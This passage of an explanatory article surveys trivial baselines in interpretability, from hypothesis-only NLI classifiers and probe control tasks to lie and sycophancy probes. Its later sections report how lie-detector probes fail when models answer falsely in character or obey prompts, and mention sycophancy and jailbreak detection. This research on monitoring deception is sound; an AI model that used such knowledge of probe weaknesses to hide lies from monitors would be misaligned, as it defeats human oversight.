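# Trivial strategies that score well on interpretability metrics, and the baselines that expose them

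## What interpretability metrics measure, and what dataset artifacts taught

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. They might claim, for example, that one layer tracks whether a noun is plural, or that a few dozen components compare two numbers. A network consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can confirm such a claim by inspecting them, so researchers rely on scores. A trivial strategy is a procedure that can do well on some of these scores without using any knowledge of the network, such as always giving the most common answer or copying the input. Researchers usually expose one with a baseline, a comparison score obtained without the thing the claim is about. Much of what people know about trivial strategies comes from language processing research around 2018, when researchers found that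 models could pass reasoning tests with half of each question missing.

### Layers, activations and four kinds of claim

A language model receives a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to these vectors. The layer's attention module carries information between positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the vector at a given layer as the starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. An activation is the vector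 at one layer and one position while the model processes a particular input. Later layers use the activations of earlier ones, so researchers examine activations to learn what the model has computed partway through.

Interpretability researchers make four kinds of claim and test each differently. The first is that a network's activations encode a property, such as a word's part of speech. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and report its accuracy on new examples. The second is that certain words of the input, or a region of an image, caused the output. Researchers delete that part and measure how much the output changes. The third is that a particular set of components produced the output. The standard test is patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the network into another, and the metric is the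 share of the difference between the two outputs that the copy restores. The fourth is that a description of the network's inner state is accurate. If the description is in words, the metric is how well a reader can predict the network's behaviour from it, and if it is a mathematical reconstruction of an activation, the metric is the remaining error.

Faithfulness has no fixed meaning in this work, but in the broadest sense it is how far an explanation matches what the network does, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups. They stress that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together. In their example, if a heatmap highlights the bird in a picture, a viewer will tend to approve of both the model and the heatmap. But the model may have relied on the background, in which case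 the heatmap is wrong.

Nobody can compute faithfulness in that broad sense directly, so each method has its own stand-in. For methods that assign importance scores to components, Barez and colleagues define it as agreement between those scores and the measured effects of intervening on the components. People who study circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task) often call a circuit faithful if removing it destroys the behaviour and keeping only the circuit preserves it. For highlighted input words, the stand-in is the deletion test.

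Definitions of completeness vary at least as much. Barez and colleagues use the term for how much of a behaviour the chosen components account for. For methods that reconstruct activations, they measure it by how much of the network's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, or by the share of variance that the reconstruction misses. For methods that divide an output among the input words, completeness means that the words' scores add up to the change in output between the actual text and some neutral replacement. Some of the earlier reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues tabulate treat completeness as one half of "fidelity", while a scheme of twelve properties lists "output-completeness" separately from correctness. Two papers can therefore both report a complete or faithful explanation but have measured unrelated things, and a trivial strategy that scores well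 under one definition may fail under another.

### Right answers without the premise

Natural language inference was for years a standard test of whether a model understands language. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Because the label describes the relation between the two sentences, a system that never sees the premise should do about as well as always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI.

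Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a system in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They used an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, and gave it only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

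The cause was the shortcuts crowd workers took to write quickly. For a false sentence, many of them used a negation such as *nobody* or *never*. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, and for an undecided one, they added a purpose or a reason. Gururangan and colleagues traced part of this to the instructions, whose example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Both words are among the strongest markers of entailment in the finished data. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that language models also leave artifacts when they write the hypotheses in place of crowd workers.

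In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them and scored 69.00% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that participants play in an event, it scored 86.57%, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets it just predicted the most common label, so the problem depends on the dataset and has to be measured on each one.

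These results don't prove that a model with access to both sentences ignores the premise. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and items it got wrong (hard), then ran full models on each part. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The overall score was therefore inflated, but 72.7% is still well above chance, and some easy items are easy for legitimate reasons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

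Benchmarks that pair a question with source material had the same problem. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) studied a dataset of questions about photographs. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy on those questions. Across the dataset, always giving the most common answer scored 27.38%, and a model that read only the question scored 48.21%. Adding the image to the same architecture raised accuracy by only about six points, to 54.40%. To fix this, the team collected a second, similar photograph with a different answer for each question, so that a model without the image must get one of the two wrong. Balancing the answers over the whole dataset would not have been enough,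 because the cue lies in the link between a question's wording and its answer.

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) retrained existing models on data in which the passages no longer matched the questions. On fill-in-the-verb questions from children's books, a model with only the question scored 55.7%, and the same model with the story scored 52.5%. On SQuAD, a dataset where the answer is a stretch of the passage, the question-only model scored only 4.0 on a word-overlap measure, against 79.1 for the full model. Part of that gap comes from the format, since a model can hardly select words from a passage it does not have. Still, SQuAD shows that a dataset can pass this test, so failing it is informative.

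### Cues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can find only cues in the hypothesis, so a dataset on which it scores poorly may still contain other shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined shortcuts that involve both sentences but require no understanding of either. The broadest, lexical overlap, assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" wrongly entails "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower version accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The narrowest accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". These rules often work on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, lexical overlap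 gives the correct label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for 261.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right label for half of them and the wrong label for the other half. BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was nearly perfect where the shortcut worked. Where the shortcut failed, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units, with chance at 50%. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers averaging 76%, but the workers were almost equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were not relying on the shortcut. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reported that its fine-tuned comparison models still answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS.

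BERT had enough capacity to do well on HANS, since its accuracy rose to 100% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. When they withheld some sentence types from the added examples, the improvement became uneven. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment, probably because the added passives all carried the opposite label and BERT had learned a new shortcut from them.

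Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. Systems that answer directly, without first reasoning at length, kept 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose makers had tried to keep such cues out. To rule out memorization, they also built 368 new items that no model could have seen. With the nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items without its cues, so they do benefit from the cues. Yet with the sentences intact, the same models labelled 93–98% of the cue-free items correctly, which shows that they could also draw the inference. A high hypothesis-only score therefore means the test is not good evidence of the ability, but it leaves open whether a particular model has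 it.

### The rule that carries over

A score can be credited to an ability only after measuring how well one can score without it. Researchers did this for language benchmarks by withholding the premise, the image or the passage, or by constructing cases in which the shortcut and the ability give different answers. Testing an interpretability claim this way means withholding the trained network. One can train a predictor on the text alone, with no access to activations (an input-only baseline), or apply the method to a randomized network, which has the same architecture but random numbers in place of its trained weights. If the comparison scores as high as the original, the original score is no evidence about what the network learned. Interpretability researchers often skip this step. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's standing problems, and the comparisons they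 say papers leave out include random activations and purely behavioural methods.

A trivial strategy is any way to score well on a metric without the knowledge of the network that the metric is meant to test. Gameability is a formal counterpart of this idea for written explanations. Whether a strategy is trivial depends on the claim that the metric is used to support. A hypothesis-only classifier, for example, learns real facts about how crowd workers phrase things, so it would be a good tool for studying them.

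The definition also covers trivial strategies that people build on purpose, usually to make a point. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

More often a system drifts into the strategy and nobody notices. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives the reason in one line. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest training loss open to a model that ignores the image exceeds the lowest loss open to any model by exactly

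$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

that is, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question, minus what remains after seeing the image as well. Where the questions nearly give the answers away, this quantity is close to zero, and training has almost nothing with which to push the model towards the image. An interpretability method that someone tunes against a metric is open to the same drift, whether an optimizer does the tuning or a researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the best. Publication does not reliably catch it, since Kaushik and Lipton suspect that papers introducing a dataset fare better with reviewers when they omit unflattering comparisons. And reading the outputs may not help either. The X-ray explanations from the model that Asadi and colleagues trained without images were in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

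## Probes for grammar: common labels, memorized words and random encoders

Much of what researchers know about trivial strategies for probes comes from work on grammar, where linguists have already labelled large collections of text. Researchers train a probe by running a new dataset, labelled for the property of interest, through the finished network and fitting the probe to predict the labels from the resulting activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The network's weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the network had already learned.

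### Always giving the most common label

Suppose a researcher probes for whether a noun is plural, and 900 of the 1,000 test nouns are singular. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "singular" scores 90%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy within each of the $K$ classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct answers in class } k}{\text{items in class } k}$$

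The constant answer gets every singular noun right and every plural noun wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. A probe that also labeled 20 of the 100 plurals correctly would have 92% accuracy but only 60% balanced accuracy.

Real datasets can be nearly as lopsided. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) probed GPT-2's activations for whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A linear probe scored 81.21%, but always giving the more common answer scores 78.33%. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) probed for the number of open brackets in Python code, where high counts are rare. Overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points.

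Balancing the classes keeps a constant answer from scoring well, but other shortcuts can still work. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tests with the same number of examples in every class. In one, the probe must tell whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense, and the target verb forms in the test set never appear as targets in training. A classifier that saw only which words the sentence contained still scored 77.7%, against 50% for a constant answer. Most sentences keep to one tense, so the classifier can often infer the answer from the other verbs.

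### Giving each word its usual tag

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so giving each test word its most frequent tag in the training data, regardless of the sentence around it, is a much stronger trivial strategy than giving every word the same tag. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that this strategy scores 89.9% on *Wall Street Journal* articles labelled with 45 tags. It scores 71.6% on supertagging, a harder task with 1,327 labels that describe a word's role in its sentence.

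The lookup table is an input-only baseline, since it needs the text but no activations. A probe can learn the same table, because the activation at a word's position usually identifies the word, and a probe with enough capacity can memorize each word's tag. Zhang and Bowman observed this when they trained probes on random word vectors, which carry no information except which word is which. These probes scored about 90%, almost the same as the lookup table. When a probe scores 97% on a trained network, most of that accuracy may therefore come from memorized words.

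### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. For each word in the vocabulary, they draw one of the 45 tags at random, roughly in proportion to how common the tags are in real text. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so if *love* draws "determiner", it is labeled a determiner in every sentence. They train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these random tags, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. They call the difference selectivity. Because the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by learning each word's tag separately.

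A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activation for each tag, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but raised accuracy on the random tags to 92.8%, so selectivity fell to 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and lowered it by only 0.1 points on the real ones. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

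Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its recurrent layers process a sentence one word at a time and carry information from each word to the next. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Larger probe: accuracy | Larger probe: selectivity |
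|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are about as accurate as probes on the random layer, and slightly less accurate when the larger probe is used, but the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that reaches 96.6% accuracy there has to rely on something other than memorized words. If they are right, the first layer's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

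### Why random encoders score well

The random layer in that comparison benefited from the trained word vectors beneath it. Zhang and Bowman randomized the whole encoder (the network that turns the text into activations), including the word vectors, and left it untrained. Probes on its first recurrent layer still scored 93.7% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 97.0% for the best trained encoder. On supertagging, which requires context, they still scored 85.4%, almost 14 points above the lookup table and 8 below the best trained encoder.

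Probes can score well on random encoders because random weights scramble the input but destroy little of the information in it. A layer with random weights turns different inputs into different vectors, and in hundreds of dimensions those vectors are usually far enough apart for a classifier to distinguish. In a recurrent network, the activation at each word also contains some information about the neighbouring words. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which combinations of words go with which tag. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's weights random and train only the classifier on top.

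Zhang and Bowman tested whether memorized words explain the random encoders' scores by training probes to name a nearby word from the activation at a given position. The probes were more accurate on random encoders than on any trained one, so the trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from keeping more information about the words. When they cut the tagging probe's training data to 1%, which left few word combinations to memorize, its accuracy on the random encoder fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% of a lookup table built from the same data. The probe still reached 94.8% on the best trained encoder.

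Random encoders can also reproduce patterns reported in trained models. Earlier work on translation models reported that the first layer is better for part-of-speech tagging than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in their random encoders (93.7% and 90.5%), so it may result from the architecture rather than from anything the models learned.

### What should a probe measure?

Not everyone accepts that memorization is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations $R$ contain about the tag $T$:

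$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains of it once one knows the activation. A probe's prediction error gives an upper bound on the second term, and so a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large. Restricting it to keep it from learning the task makes no sense, because there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

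Their next argument undermines probing itself. A network such as BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. The same is true of a random encoder that gives different sentences different activations, so the amount of information can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

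Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves these tasks almost perfectly, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They prefer to keep the real labels and degrade the activations, replacing each one with a vector for the word that is the same in every context. They then measure how much information is lost. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's activations carry more information than these word vectors in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's activations carry more information in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

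The two kinds of control may differ less than this suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are equivalent ways to control a probe. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments also reveal a weakness in their position. In several languages, BERT did worse than the word vectors, which is impossible in theory because the word can be recovered from BERT's activation. They attribute this to limited training data. Real probes are never perfect, so it matters how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues agree, and they call for a rigorous way to measure this.

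Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one. They imagine a sender who has both the activations $x$ and the labels $y$, and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the version that is easier to run, the sender transmits a first block of $m$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the data. With $B$ blocks in all, the total is

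$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Here $q_b$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and the total roughly doubles at each step. A probe that has to memorize thousands of words gives a longer code than one that learns the tags from a few examples, even if both end up equally accurate.

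On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (173 against 302 kilobits). A second method, which includes the description of the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results. Voita and Titov point out that earlier researchers had distinguished trained networks from random ones by shrinking either the probe or its training data, both of which accounted for effort indirectly. The measure remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the block-by-block formula among its implementation details.

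Li and colleagues found that control tasks can also rank methods differently from tests on a randomized network. Their prompting method has GPT-2 itself output the tag, and trains only a prefix of artificial token vectors placed before the text. They compared it with a linear probe and a larger probe, on both the trained GPT-2 and a randomized copy. On the randomized copy, prompting scored 13.14% on part-of-speech tags, barely above the 12.58% for always giving the most common tag, while the larger probe scored 47.89%. By this comparison, prompting learns the least on its own. But on the trained network, prompting scored 74.48% on the random-tag control, more than either probe, so it had the worst selectivity of the three methods.

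To resolve the contradiction, they ran the control task on the randomized network too. Accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for the larger probe, from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear one and from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorize, changing the network would not have affected it, so it must also depend on how easily words can be identified from the activations. Low selectivity is therefore not proof that a probe is too powerful. This finding is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relied on differences in how easily words can be identified.

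The same experiment shows that a randomized network can be a much weaker baseline than a lookup table, so a probe that beats the network still needs to be compared with the table. Probes on Zhang and Bowman's random encoder reached 93.7% accuracy, while probes on the randomized GPT-2 scored less than 48% on a similar tagging task. The architectures and datasets differ, and Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data.

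### Controls for position

Giving each word a random tag works as a control when the property being probed belongs to single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend this control to whole sentences. Probes for lying and other properties of a text need their own controls. The general method is to find the feature a probe could exploit and randomize the labels with respect to it. In two papers from 2026, that feature is position in the sequence.

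Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took the activation at each token of a model's written reasoning and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They counted a patch as a success if the model then answered correctly, and trained linear probes on the activations to predict which patches would succeed. On average only 17% of patches succeeded in LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of their two models, so always predicting failure would be about 83% accurate. They therefore reported AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a constant prediction.

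Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by working out the position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate and removes any other signal. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes for LLaMA scored 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls, so position explains only a small part of the score. For one task on the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe scored 0.524, slightly below the first control. These controls rule out only position, and a probe that recognized particular words in the reasoning could still beat both.

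Jiang trained small networks on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only the position in the sequence to predict them. With eleven possible depths, random guessing is right 9.1% of the time, but guessing the most likely depth for each position is right 24.2% of the time. The control probes scored almost exactly 24.2%, while the probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

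Another shortcut is to count symbols. When Jiang probed for the type of the innermost open bracket, the number of symbols so far was enough to score 75.5%. Jiang then built a test set of matched cases on which counting scores exactly 50%, much as Goyal and colleagues had paired photographs. On this set, a probe of a transformer's third layer scored 96.1% if the transformer had been trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% if it had been trained to predict the depth.

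### Does the network use what the probe finds?

If a probe beats all these baselines, the activations encode the property in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

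A common test of use is to delete what the probe found. A linear probe defines a direction $\hat{w}$, and researchers remove the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

When researchers try to delete a property from a network's activations, they conclude that the network needed the property if its accuracy drops, and that it didn't if its accuracy holds. Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion leaves the property in place. A new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the old one. Both probes scored 1.000 for bracket depth in a transformer. In another network, which tracked whether its input had contained an odd or even number of ones, the old probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988.

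A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation stores the property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can recover $y$ perfectly. If the network uses the first copy, its accuracy falls sharply even though the activation still contains $y$. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though it depends on $y$.

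Jiang instead repeats the deletion, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance, and then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The results showed that the near-zero effects of deleting a single direction had been badly misleading. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering three objects, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, and deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%.

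Repeated deletion has limits too. For bracket depth, it reached Jiang's cap of 100 out of 128 directions in every network, and deleting that many random directions is itself destructive. In the larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance within the allowed number of deletions in only 4 of 16 cases. In one of the small networks, deleting 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), and the network still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. The network evidently didn't need the property in a form that a linear probe can detect at that layer, but it may have kept a nonlinear copy that the method can't remove.

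## Probes for lying and other hidden states: reading surface wording

Probes for lying usually need two separate sets of texts, whereas a probe for parts of speech can take its positive and negative examples from the same texts, because almost any sentence contains both nouns and verbs. Researchers may, for example, tell a model to be honest in one set and to deceive in the other. The instructions then have different wording, and the model may be playing a character in only one of the sets. A probe can use any of these differences to separate the sets without detecting dishonesty. Probes for benchmark contamination, which are supposed to reveal whether a model saw a test's questions during training, have a similar problem, because the seen and unseen questions often come from different years or websites.

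### Comparing a probe with the text

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats two baselines. The first always predicts the most common label, and the second is a text classifier trained on the same labels. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts.

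Surface wording predicts some properties better than others. For toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF alone reaches an AUROC of 0.90–0.98, since slurs and stock phrases are easy to spot. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a Gemma model, TF-IDF scored 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probes beat it by only 0.01–0.03. On a Llama model, they beat it by 0.03–0.08.

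Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained text classifiers on the data behind several well-known probes. One set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. The text classifiers scored 92–98%, because language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, and had included many clues. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy does not show whether the chat model represents its user.

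Probes for truth did better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On nine of the eleven datasets Garg checked, the text classifier scored between 45% and 65%, where chance is about 50%. The other two datasets compare numbers, as in "fifty is larger than twenty", and on these it scored 99% and 97%. A text classifier trained on the "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the same number words now went with the opposite answer. The published probe for a model with 13 billion parameters made nearly the same mistake, with 7% accuracy. But probes trained on both number datasets scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier scored 49%. Number words don't help with translations, so the probes must have been using something else.

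### A worked example

Suppose a lie probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labelled answers has 0.93. If the test set contains 100 lies and 100 honest answers, one can form 10,000 pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The probe ranks 9,500 of these pairs correctly, the text classifier 9,300 and a coin toss about 5,000. The share of the probe's advantage over guessing that the text classifier doesn't match is

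$$\frac{0.95-0.93}{0.95-0.50}\approx 0.04.$$

Even this 4% is doubtful, because with so few answers each score has a standard error of about 0.02, and a better text classifier might close the gap. Garg's preferred measure divides the gap by the difference between the text classifier's score and a perfect score, which here gives 0.02/0.07, or 29%. This makes the result from the same 200 pairs look much stronger. When the text classifier's score is already close to perfect, Garg compares the raw scores instead.

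The probe and the text classifier might rank the answers similarly for different reasons, so the classifier's 0.93 does not prove that the probe relies on wording. Conditional probing gives more evidence by training another classifier on the text features and the activations together. If this combined classifier scored 0.99, the activations would add 0.06 to what the text provides, three times what subtracting the two original scores suggests, but if it scored 0.95, they would add only 0.02.

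### Lie probes under role-play

A simple text classifier may miss cues that depend on the model as well as the text, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such cues by changing the test set. They had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as the default assistant and once falsely in character, giving 8,916 responses. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the default assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues want a monitor to catch these answers because they can mislead users as much as lies told out of character, though by a different definition an actor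 who speaks a false line isn't lying.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In the original data, the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) reveals the label, since every true answer comes after "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one comes after a description of a character. To remove this cue, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. This also reversed two other cues, because in that context the true answer is less likely and goes against the prompt.

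Three further test sets each set truth against a single cue, so a probe that follows the cue scores below 0.5:

- **Likelihood:** a game rewards wrong answers for many rounds, until the model finds a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer either way.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the answer in a particular kind of bracket, and only the wrong answer uses it.

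The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
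| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
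| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. When both answers followed the same prompt, two of these fell below chance, and the "Did you lie?" probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one usually ranked obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", had been badly wrong on the original data.

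The test contained answers the model would never have given in that context, but this can't fully explain why the probes failed. Von Klinski and colleagues checked by placing both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

Their own probe is trained on the chat-format statements and on questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. Its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since they built the training data to break that link. Its improvement on the characters, from 0.885 to 0.976, is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on them. Other cues probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three single-cue tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

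### Truth or the expected answer

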